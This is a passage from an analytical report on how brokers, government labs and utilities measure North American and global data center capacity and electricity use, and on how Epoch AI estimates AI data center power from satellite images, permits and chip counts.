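JLL counts capacity as absorbed when a tenant signs, whereas CBRE waits until the tenant moves in. For example, JLL's mid-2025 survey recorded 70 MW of absorption in Toronto, including a 64 MW deployment that the neocloud CoreWeave had announced in Cambridge, Ontario. JLL justified the practice by citing "the restrictive market conditions." In Northern Virginia, preleasing and commitments to custom-built space made up 88% of absorption in the first half of 2025. Phoenix absorbed only 10 MW, partly because of strong preleasing in earlier years, according to JLL, which doesn't count capacity again when the tenant moves in.

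JLL's totals for 2024 confirm that absorption did not mean tenants moving in. JLL reported 4.4 GW of absorption and 2.6 GW of completions. If tenants had moved into all 4.4 GW, the other 1.8 GW would have had to come from vacant space. But less than 0.4 GW was vacant when the year began, about 3% of an inventory of some 11 GW.

The choice of definition made less difference while leasing was fairly steady. For Northern Virginia in the first half of 2025, JLL reported 647 MW and CBRE reported 539 MW, according to GlobeSt's *Data center vacancy hits record low despite sharp growth in development* (2025). Tenants sign a year or more before they move in, so the two measures give similar numbers when leasing changes little from year to year. When signing accelerates, JLL's figure rises immediately, while CBRE's rises only after the buildings are ready.

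JLL's 2026 figures appear to follow the same convention. Steele (2026) reported that builders completed 1.7 GW in Austin and San Antonio in the first half of the year, while the market absorbed 796 MW. If the 796 MW had been move-ins, about 900 MW would have been vacant in that market alone, more than JLL's 1% vacancy rate allows for the whole continent. JLL had probably counted most of the 1.7 GW earlier, when tenants or owners committed to it.

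The wider survey also raised the absorption figure. Steele described 25 GW as double the level of a year earlier, which implies about 12.5 GW for the first half of 2025. JLL's original figure for those six months was 2.2 GW. Comparing 25 GW with 2.2 GW would suggest that demand had grown elevenfold in a year, when it had doubled on a consistent count. That is still much faster than the 12% rise in CBRE's absorption figure, which is limited by construction.

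It is less clear whether the 25 GW includes data centers that hyperscalers are building for themselves. JLL's pipeline allows a rough test:

| | End of 2025 (GW) | Mid-2026 (GW) | Change (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committed capacity under construction | 32 | 63 | +31 |
| Hyperscaler-owned | 14 | 28 | +14 |
| Preleased by tenants | 18 | 35 | +17 |

These figures are approximate because JLL rounds its totals and shares. New commitments should equal the change in the table plus completions during the half-year, because finished buildings leave the pipeline. Leases alone would therefore come to 17 GW plus leased completions, and leases and hyperscaler-owned construction together would come to at least 31 GW. The reported 25 GW falls between the two. JLL may record some commitments before construction starts, which would make the comparison less exact. Steele wrote that hyperscalers were meeting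 their needs "through both leasing and self-building", so the 25 GW probably includes at least some of their own projects.

The two brokers' figures also differ because of geography, and they differ even in markets both cover. In Atlanta, JLL recorded 918 MW of absorption in the first half of 2026. CBRE's Atlanta figure must be below 468 MW, because CBRE ranked Northern Virginia first with that total. In Dallas-Fort Worth, JLL counted more than 2 GW of completions in six months, more than all the capacity CBRE has ever counted there (1,433 MW).

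Even with leases on unbuilt capacity included, net new commitments in CBRE's eight markets were only about 4.9 GW for the year to mid-2026. JLL counted five times as much in six months, so most of the remaining gap must come from places outside those eight markets and from hyperscalers' own buildings.

### Pipelines of 66 GW and 7.5 GW

JLL's pipeline almost doubled in six months, from 35 GW to more than 66 GW, and nearly all the growth was outside established markets. Batson and Davalos (2026), in *North America Data Center Report Midyear 2026*, put 77% of the capacity under construction in new regional markets, up from 64% at the end of 2025. Capacity under construction therefore rose from about 22 to 51 GW in new regional markets, but only from about 13 to 15 GW in established ones.

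Much of this capacity was in Texas. JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2026) reported 6.5 GW under construction in the state at the end of 2025, and JLL's inventory for its Texas markets adds up to about 4.5 GW, for a total of about 11 GW. By mid-2026, Texas had 26 GW built or under construction, about 15 GW more than half a year earlier. West Texas, which gained the most, had only 200 MW in operation at the start of 2026.

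CBRE's count includes little of this. Its eight markets had 7.5 GW under construction at mid-2026, about half of JLL's 15 GW for established markets. The two firms define established markets differently, but a twofold gap is roughly what one would expect, since hyperscalers own about 40% of JLL's pipeline. JLL's other 51 GW is mostly in places that CBRE's main series doesn't cover.

Some of the apparent move to new regions came from the change in JLL's method. At the end of 2024, JLL reported that 78% of leasable capacity under construction was in primary markets. In mid-2025 it still described demand as "concentrated in core markets", with Northern Virginia and Dallas taking half of all absorption. JLL then added hyperscalers' own projects and more than 40 markets to its survey, which put most of the pipeline outside the primary markets. Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push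 North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale* (2026) observed that JLL had "effectively reset the statistical baseline". The later rise in that share from 64% to 77% is better evidence of a real shift, because both figures come from the wider survey.

JLL's committed share needs a similar correction because it includes hyperscalers' own projects. Without them, the share falls from 95% to about 91% for mid-2026, and from 92% to about 87% for the end of 2025. Both are still above CBRE's 80%, possibly because few developers would build a huge campus in a remote area without a tenant. The capacity with no user yet is about 3.3 GW by JLL's count and 1.5 GW by CBRE's.

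At the 2025 rate of completions, builders would need more than seven years to finish JLL's pipeline but under three to finish CBRE's. JLL is therefore either assuming a very large increase in the pace of construction or counting later phases of campuses where only the first buildings are going up. At the end of 2025, JLL was tracking more than ten projects of at least 1 GW, and projects that large rarely open all at once.

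### Hemispheric and global counts

Brokers appear to disagree about when a project becomes "under construction". Cushman & Wakefield counted 37.7 GW under construction across North and South America in mid-2026. JLL's pipeline is 75% larger, although JLL covers a smaller area.

Suppose a developer plans a 1 GW campus and has started on the first 200 MW. One firm could count 1,000 MW as under construction, while another could count 200 MW as under construction and 800 MW as planned. Cushman & Wakefield could be using the second method, since it reports a separate total for planned projects that, at 285 GW, is large enough to include many unstarted phases. This explanation is a guess, but such differences would affect gigawatt campuses most, and these make up a growing share of JLL's pipeline.

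Global totals differ by almost as much. Knight Frank's *Taking Stock of Sustainability* (2025) put operational capacity worldwide at just over 25 GW in 2020 and more than 57 GW in November 2025. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), published two months later, forecast that adding nearly 100 GW by 2030 would double world capacity, which implies that capacity was already about 100 GW.

Combining figures from different brokers can give misleading shares. JLL's 39 GW for the United States and Canada is about 39% of JLL's world total but 68% of Knight Frank's. Only the 39% share compares figures from the same firm, and JLL's regional and global surveys may not use identical rules.

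CBRE's global survey is narrower, covering only the 16 largest markets. They had 16 GW of inventory in the first quarter of 2026, according to World Property Journal's *Global AI Demand Drives Data Center Crunch, Construction Boom*. Average vacancy was 6.7%, down from 8.3% a year earlier. CBRE published both this rate and the 1.4% rate for the same half-year, and labeled both correctly. The global average includes some of the fullest U.S. markets, so vacancy must be well above 6.7% in some of the others, and the extreme shortage is mainly in North America.

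### Which count to use

None of these totals separates AI from other computing. For other questions, which total to use depends mainly on whether the capacity has to be leasable and whether it has to be already built.

| Count | What it covers | Latest total | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRE, primary markets | Wholesale colocation in eight US metropolitan areas | 10.9 GW, mid-2026 | Vacancy, rents and growth in established markets since 2022 |
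| JLL, older series | Leased capacity in 17 US and Canadian markets | 15.5 GW, mid-2025 | Leased vacancy across more of the continent, up to mid-2025 |
| JLL, wider series | Leased and hyperscaler-owned capacity in the United States and Canada | 39 GW, end of 2025 | Total capacity, and construction in places such as West Texas |
| JLL, absorption | Space taken up, including leases on unbuilt capacity, in the same area | 25 GW, first half of 2026 | New commitments by tenants and, probably, hyperscalers building for themselves |
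| Cushman & Wakefield | North and South America | 50.3 GW, mid-2026 | Comparing operating, unfinished and planned capacity |
| CBRE, global | The 16 largest markets worldwide | 16 GW, early 2026 | Comparing vacancy in North America with the world's main markets |
| Knight Frank | Operational capacity worldwide | 57 GW, late 2025 | World growth since 2020 |
| JLL, global | Capacity worldwide | About 100 GW, end of 2025 | A rough North American share, using JLL's own regional total |

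## How much electricity data centers use

Brokers count the power that data centers can supply to computers. It is harder to find out how much electricity the computers use, and one well-known figure for it actually measures the capacity of data centers still under construction. The figure comes from *Explained* (Zewe, 2025), an MIT News article which says that the power requirements of North American data centers rose from 2,688 MW to 5,341 MW during 2023, partly because of generative AI. The claim has spread widely because it seems to show demand doubling in the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

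Both numbers come from JLL's report on the second half of 2023, by Beets and Hartnett. Bashir, Donti and colleagues (2024) cited that report in *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* and correctly described the figures as capacity under construction, "measured using the datacenter power requirement", meaning in megawatts. Zewe drew on their paper for her article but left out "under construction", though she kept the phrase about power requirements.

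JLL's own announcement confirms the original meaning. Steele (2024), in *JLL’s new North American Data Center Report shows strong data center demand*, put capacity under construction in primary and secondary markets at more than 5.3 GW. The 2022 figure is also consistent with that meaning. The trade publication BD+C reported that JLL counted 1,939 MW under construction in six US markets that year, which leaves about 750 MW for JLL's other markets.

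### Checking the claim against electricity use

As a total for all data centers, 5,341 MW is far too low. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research center, estimated that the country's data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average draw:

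176,000,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 20,100 MW, or about 20 GW

That is nearly four times 5,341 MW, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. A constant draw of 5,341 MW would use only 47 TWh in a year. The 2022 figure of 2,688 MW would use 24 TWh, less than half of the 58 TWh that Berkeley Lab estimated for 2014. It is also lower than the 4,097 MW of leasable capacity that CBRE's eight markets alone had at the end of 2022.

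The growth rate is also wrong. Capacity under construction doubled in 2023, but Berkeley Lab later put the growth in electricity use at only 14% in 2024. Many of the unfinished buildings would not have drawn power for some time. Data Center Frontier's *Quest for Power, Land Banking, Submarket Migration Defines Current Data Center Trends* cited JLL's finding that much of the capacity without a tenant was at least two years away in most primary markets.

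Smith (2025) warned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that converting average power draw into capacity can be tricky. An average draw of 20 GW could come from 25 GW of data center capacity running at 80% or 50 GW running at 40%.

### How Berkeley Lab makes its estimate

The US government does not yet collect meter readings from all data centers, so Berkeley Lab starts with equipment sales. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated the estimate in June 2026, using shipment data from the market research firms IDC and Omdia. They first work out how many servers are running:

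installed servers = last year's installed servers + shipments − retirements

Assuming AI servers last five years, those retiring in 2026 shipped in 2021. By this count, the country had 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained AI chips.

The next step is average power per server. A server rarely runs at its rated maximum, and it still draws power when idle:

average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

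An AI server with a rated maximum of 10 kilowatts might draw 7 when working and 2 when idle. If it handles users' requests and is busy 20% of the time, it averages (7 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.8) = 3 kilowatts. The same server would average 6 kilowatts if it were training a model and busy 80% of the time. The 7-kilowatt figure is hypothetical, but the idle draw of 20% of the rated maximum and both utilization rates match the Berkeley assumptions for 2030.

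Finally, Smith and colleagues multiply average power by the 8,760 hours in a year, add up the results for all types of server, storage and network equipment, and multiply the total by PUE to include cooling and electrical losses. They put average PUE at 1.145 for AI facilities in 2024 and 1.45 for all data centers. The server averaging 3 kilowatts would therefore account for about 30 MWh a year in an AI facility.

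The results convert to average power as follows. The 2023, 2025 and 2026 totals are calculated from the growth rates that Smith and colleagues published, and the totals from 2025 on are partly or wholly projections.

| Year | Electricity use (TWh) | Average draw (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 168 | 19 |
| 2024 | 192 | 22 |
| 2025 | 234 | 27 |
| 2026 | 302 | 34 |
| 2028 | 464 | 53 |
| 2030 | 649 | 74 |

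The estimate for 2023 is now about 5% below the original 176 TWh, mainly because IDC lowered its count of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and because Smith and colleagues changed their assumptions about inference. In the 2024 edition, they assumed that inference servers were busy 40% of the time. Industry experts then told them that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the time. In the new edition, they assume utilization rises to only 20% by 2030, though hardly any measurements exist to confirm either number.

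Smith and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter:

| Case | Change from the main estimate | Use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | – | 649 |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 |
| More custom chips | 15% more chips such as Google's | 664 |
| Shorter life | AI servers last four years, not five | 590 |
| Busier inference | Idle power and inference utilization both 30%, not 20% | 782 |
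| All low values | Lowest value of every assumption | 521 |
| All high values | Highest value of every assumption | 843 |

The "busier inference" case adds 133 TWh, or an average of 15 GW, without adding servers or buildings, so electricity use can change substantially while capacity stays the same.

Other weaknesses probably push the estimate up. IDC has no data on how many custom AI chips end up abroad, so Smith and colleagues assume that all of them go to US data centers. The formula also counts servers as using electricity once they ship, even if they are still waiting for a building or a power connection. The projections don't allow for grid shortages, which could hold up many projects and make actual use in 2030 lower even if the chip forecasts were right.

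### Other national estimates and the share used by AI

Three other organizations publish widely used estimates. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for the electricity industry, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the US government's energy statistics agency, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body.

| Source | Recent US use | US use in 2030 | Starting point | Treatment of AI |
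|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh (521–843) | Equipment shipments | Counts AI servers separately |
| EPRI | 177–192 TWh in 2024 | 380–790 TWh | Data center projects in each state | Estimates AI's share of total use |
| EIA | About 105 TWh in 2025, servers only | – | Servers in commercial buildings | Combines AI and other servers in its 2025 figure |
| IEA | – | About 430 TWh | Equipment, much like Berkeley Lab | Can separate AI by type of server |

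EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) estimated that AI accounts for 15% to 25% of current data center electricity use. Applying that share to EPRI's total for 2024 gives 27 to 48 TWh, or an average of 3 to 5.5 GW. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) estimated the share at 10% to 20%. By either estimate, most of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 was for work other than AI.

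Smith and colleagues expect this to reverse by 2030, when AI servers would use 55% of the total. Adding cooling and electrical losses, at the PUE they give for AI facilities, raises that share to about 62%, which still excludes AI's share of storage and networks. Dividing electricity use by type of server only approximates AI's share, since AI chips can do other work and AI models can run on ordinary processors. Smith and colleagues try to account for AI models on ordinary processors by including AI servers that have no AI chips.

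EPRI and Berkeley Lab give overlapping ranges for 2030. Berkeley Lab bases its range on forecasts of chip sales, while EPRI uses the data centers that companies have finished, started or announced. A chip shortage would affect Berkeley Lab's estimate more directly, and a shortage of sites would affect EPRI's. The overlap offers limited reassurance because the ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap anyway. EPRI's highest figure is more than twice its lowest. Their coverage also differs slightly, because EPRI's capacity estimates include cryptocurrency mining and Berkeley Lab's electricity estimates exclude it.

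Smith and colleagues cite an IEA figure, published in early 2025, that is a third below their own, although the methods are similar. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. Shipment forecasts have been changing quickly. Forecasters have cut the number of AI chips they expect to ship in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips.

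EIA's estimate covers less equipment. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) estimates that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025. Facilities Dive reported EIA's forecast that commercial sales would grow 2.2% to about 1,530 TWh in 2026. That implies sales of about 1,500 TWh in 2025, of which servers used about 105 TWh. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that servers and storage used about 124 TWh in 2024. Storage accounts for some of the difference, but EIA's estimate is probably lower even for the same equipment.

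The long-range forecasts are much further apart. EIA expects servers to use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. Berkeley Lab's main estimate is that servers will use about 425 TWh in 2030, roughly the level EIA's low case reaches two decades later. EIA's high case assumes the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, according to Utility Dive.

National electricity totals provide a rough check on Berkeley Lab's figures. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) shows US generation rising by 230 TWh, from 4,309 TWh in 2024 to 4,539 TWh in 2026. Berkeley Lab's figures show data centers using 110 TWh more over the same two years, nearly half of that increase. That share is plausible for the fastest-growing large use of electricity, but this check would reveal only a very large error.

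Data on how much electricity data centers use may improve. EIA (2026) began three voluntary pilot studies in March, approaching 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia. On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of all data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would replace estimates of power use with figures from individual facilities.

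### Metered load in Dominion's territory

Utilities know how much power their customers draw. The most useful public figures come from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, where Dominion Energy is the main utility. In a report on the accuracy of its forecasts, PJM (2026) compared its forecast of data center load for July 2025 with the peak load that utilities reported.

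| Utility zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, mainly Virginia | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison, around Chicago | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas, New Jersey | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

The Dominion zone alone drew more than the 5,341 MW that Zewe gave for all of North America, though the Dominion figure is from a year and a half later. The zone accounted for about a fifth of Berkeley Lab's national average for 2025. EPRI estimates that data centers use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity.

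These figures measure facility power at each month's peak, so they are not directly comparable with brokers' inventory. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, a peak of 5,563 MW means about 4.0 to 4.6 GW of IT power. JLL counted 6.3 GW of leased and hyperscaler-owned capacity in Northern Virginia at the end of 2025, so peak use was roughly 63% to 73% of capacity. This estimate is uncertain because the Dominion zone extends well beyond Northern Virginia, which pushes it up, and the capacity figure is from five months later, which pushes it down.

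Boyd (2026) cautioned in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that PJM's forecasts may include large customers other than data centers. If so, PJM underestimated data center load by more than 8%. PJM also made the forecast only months before July 2025, which makes the comparison an easy test.

### Why connection requests overstate demand

PJM now expects summer peak demand to grow 3.6% a year and reach about 222 GW in 2036, according to Utility Dive. In 2021 it expected only 0.3% a year, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. Data centers account for nearly all the change. Modo Energy, an analytics firm, calculated that large loads, mainly data centers, add 35.1 GW to the forecast between 2026 and 2031. Total demand grows by slightly less, 34.6 GW, because other demand shrinks.

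Forecasts like this start with the amount of power developers request from utilities, and developers have good reasons to request more than they need. A company that needs one site may apply in several places and build wherever it can get power first. It may also request enough power for a whole campus, including phases it might never build, because adding more later could mean another long wait.

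A hypothetical company wants one 500 MW data center and applies to three utilities, so the requests total 1,500 MW. The company builds one site, and if its peak draw is 70% of the request, the grid has to supply 350 MW. The requests then add up to more than four times the eventual demand, even though nobody lied about the project.

Planners therefore discount the requests. In slides on its 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) said that only projects with a formal commitment count as "firm" and affect the auctions in which it buys future generating capacity. PJM also assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand, and that full demand is 70% of requested capacity unless there is evidence for another figure. If demand rises steadily, a 1,000 MW request adds about 233 MW to the forecast after one year and 700 MW after three.

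This stricter vetting, together with new economic and electric vehicle forecasts, lowered PJM's near-term projections. Power Magazine reported that PJM cut its peak demand forecasts by 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031. The smaller cut for 2031 suggests that PJM mostly expects data centers to be delayed rather than canceled.

EPRI goes further in discounting speculative projects, by assigning a completion rate to each stage of development:

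| EPRI scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI assumes that 70% of early-stage capacity will not be operating by 2030 even in its high scenario, and 90% in its medium scenario. These shares are not counts of duplicate or abandoned requests, and they include real projects that will open after 2030. They still suggest that much of the planned capacity should not be counted in a forecast for 2030. At the medium scenario's rates, Cushman & Wakefield's 285 GW of planned projects in the Americas would provide 28.5 GW by 2030 if all were at an early stage, and 214 GW if all were advanced.

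PJM's forecast may still be too high. If the load in Berkeley Lab's projection continued to grow by 21% in 2031, average US data center load would rise by about 55 GW between 2026 and 2031. PJM's 35 GW would be almost two-thirds of that, although the four zones in the July 2025 comparison had less than a third of the national load. Part of the gap arises because peaks are higher than averages and not all of PJM's large loads are data centers. But JLL found that construction was shifting toward Texas and other new markets, which makes a sharp rise in PJM's share less likely.

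Utilities have begun to charge for speculative data center projects. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes new tariffs for large customers and other measures to screen out weak projects. However, a utility can benefit from a high demand forecast even if some of the customers never appear, because regulators usually let utilities earn a return on what they build.

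### Forecasts since 2023

National forecasts from early in the AI boom were mostly too low. EPRI's 2024 scenarios projected that data center electricity use would grow by between 3.7% and 15% a year from 2023. Berkeley Lab now puts growth at 14% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, for a total of 80% over the three years, compared with 52% in EPRI's fastest scenario. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) raised the range for 2030 by 60%.

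Berkeley Lab's earlier forecast has held up better. In December 2024 it gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, equivalent to an average of 37 to 66 GW. The new edition's main estimate, 464 TWh, is near the middle of that range. But its figure for 2024 is at the low end of the earlier range, so electricity use has to grow faster after 2024 to reach the middle by 2028. This comparison also tests one version of a model against another. The July 2025 readings from PJM's utilities are stronger evidence because they come from meters, and they too were above forecast.

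Connection requests exaggerate data center demand, often several times over, but the forecasts planners have made after discounting those requests have sometimes been too low.

### Why electricity use lags capacity

Data center capacity has grown faster than electricity use. The inventory CBRE tracks grew 34% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, while Berkeley Lab's estimate of electricity use by data centers nationwide grew 14% and 22%. From 2023 to 2026, CBRE's mid-year inventory grew 2.4-fold and electricity use grew 1.8-fold. Part of the difference arises because CBRE covers only leasable capacity in eight markets, while the electricity figures include older company data centers that may be growing slowly or closing.

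Another part comes from the time it takes to fill a building, because tenants install servers in stages after it opens. According to EPRI, new sites take several years to reach full demand, and their actual peak is usually well below their stated maximum. This lowers average use most when construction is fastest. If capacity grows at a steady annual rate *r*, and each new building's draw rises in a straight line over *T* years, the share of total capacity still waiting to fill up is

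1 − (1 − e^(−*gT*)) ÷ (*gT*), where *g* = ln(1 + *r*)

With PJM's three-year minimum and growth of 10% a year, 13% of capacity is not yet in use. At 30% a year, about the rate JLL's figures imply for 2025, the share is 31%. Faster construction therefore makes data centers look less busy even if each tenant fills its space as fast as before.

Even full data centers draw less than their maximum power, because operators need enough inference servers for the busiest hours and keep spare equipment in case something fails. The gap is even larger when measured against grid connection capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average, so the 22 GW average draw in 2024 corresponds to about 44 GW of connections. Their projection for 2030 would require 148 GW of connections.

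Combining these sources gives a rough estimate of how much of their capacity leased and hyperscaler-owned data centers use. EPRI's 2024 report attributed about 60% to 70% of US data center load to them, with the rest in companies' own facilities and small server rooms. That share of the 27 GW average in 2025 would be 16 to 19 GW, or 11 to 16 GW of IT power at a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4. JLL's count of capacity in the United States and Canada averaged about 34.5 GW during the year, so these data centers were using roughly a third to just under half of their capacity. The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range or a little above it, because JLL's count includes Canada and these data centers' share of the load has probably risen since 2024.

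## Counting AI data centers from satellite images and permits

Electricity estimates and brokers' surveys usually combine AI with other computing and rarely identify single sites. Epoch AI instead looks for individual AI data centers, estimates the power and AI compute of each one, and tracks construction. In late November 2026, it listed 99 sites worldwide, most of them in the United States, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

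CBRE's main survey leaves out the four largest of these AI data centers, which are in Memphis, Indiana, West Texas and Ohio, outside its eight primary markets. Together they have about 3.8 GW of IT power, equal to more than a third of the 10.9 GW that CBRE counted in those markets at mid-2026. JLL's wider survey covers more of these places.

### Finding sites and dating construction

Most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases. If a report names only a county, the researchers scan free, low-resolution satellite images for newly cleared land, then buy sharper images of the most likely spots. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large cleared area with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft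 sites nearby.

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, so researchers check the equipment around it. Cooling units appear as rectangles topped with fans, on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators stand in rows along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A substation should also be nearby, because almost every data center eventually connects to the grid, even one that starts on its own gas turbines.

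Low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, and show land clearing and new roofs. Sharper images come less regularly but show whether chillers and generators are in place. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after builders finish the roof, which leaves time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of it before treating the building as operating.

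Stargate Abilene, an eight-building campus in Texas, is one of the best-documented sites. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. The table uses the construction record in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power (MW) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0 | 0 | Images show land clearing |
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars neatly parked; Building 2 still has trucks and construction equipment |
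| December 2025 | 2 | 206 | A state filing gives the expected completion date, and images agree |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but Oracle reported only 200 MW operating in April |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 | Oracle tells investors that OpenAI has received six of the eight buildings |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 | Extrapolation from the pace of Building 3 |

The last row is a projection. In March, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had the previous September, so the researchers assumed it would take a similar time to open. In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so a quarter of the listed 824 MW is unconfirmed.

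Permits provide information that satellite images can't, such as how large a half-built campus will become. US data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Many operators want enough backup to run everything, so the generators' total capacity is a clue to the site's facility power. For example, if an application listed 60 generators of 3 MW each, they could supply 180 MW. Some operators install far less backup, especially at the largest AI sites, so researchers compare the permit with other evidence. Plans also change after companies file them, and some local governments don't publish permits online.

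### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. In a modern data center, a liquid coolant carries heat away from the servers to a stream of water, which Epoch AI explains then releases it outdoors. The outdoor equipment therefore limits how much computing the building can support. The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

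IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Capacity per unit is the heat, in megawatts, that one cooling unit can remove. Cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, so it is a little above 1 and below peak PUE.

In a hypothetical case, an image shows 100 chillers, each able to remove 1.5 MW of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, they can support about 136 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility would draw about 191 MW.

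Google's data center in Omaha provided a direct check on the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute for each "cooling tower ton", and 4,396 watts per ton:

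144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building, far less than 210 MW of cooling could serve. Applying the formula to the towers alone would have more than doubled the estimate, so other evidence can matter more than an accurate fan count.

The model was nearly exact in the two cases where the researchers knew the true cooling capacity. Where they had another reference, such as a chip count, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The researchers had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. They judge that an IT power estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for an estimate of 100 MW means roughly 70 to 140 MW.

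Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), allows another comparison. In September 2025 the researchers counted 121 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a SpaceX securities filing that describes the first cluster, which came online around October, as about 110,000 chips with 210 MW of "compute power". Counting other IT equipment raises that to 239 MW. By June 2026, the filing-based method put the site at 946 MW, while the visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. The cooling estimates were 10% to 16% below those derived from the filing, though some chillers may have arrived after the September image.

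Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They corrected the estimate after realizing it was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW in operation. A misreading that gave a more plausible number would be harder to catch.

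The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon cools its chips directly with air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses roofs and generators to date the buildings, and permits and outside reports to estimate their power. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI already believed were operating.

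The researchers compared six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. For all eight buildings, the range would be 1.1 to 1.5 GW. This range is wide even though Abilene has more public information than most sites.

### From power to chips and AI compute

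When companies disclose how many chips they have installed, the researchers can estimate power without counting fans:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in its server. IT overhead, which they set at 1.14, adds the remaining IT equipment. They consider this method more reliable than the cooling model, but chip counts are harder to obtain. More often they know the power and have to work backward:

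number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the combined power of its AI chips. For servers without Nvidia chips, the researchers multiply chip power by 1.74, a factor they derived from an Nvidia server, to cover both overheads.

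The first two buildings at Abilene have 206 MW of IT power and an estimated 100,800 Nvidia chips, or about 2.04 kilowatts per chip. Dividing by 1.74 leaves about 1.17 kilowatts for the chip itself. Each chip can perform about 5.0 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the two buildings have:

100,800 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 255,000 H100-equivalents

Eight buildings have about 1.02 million.

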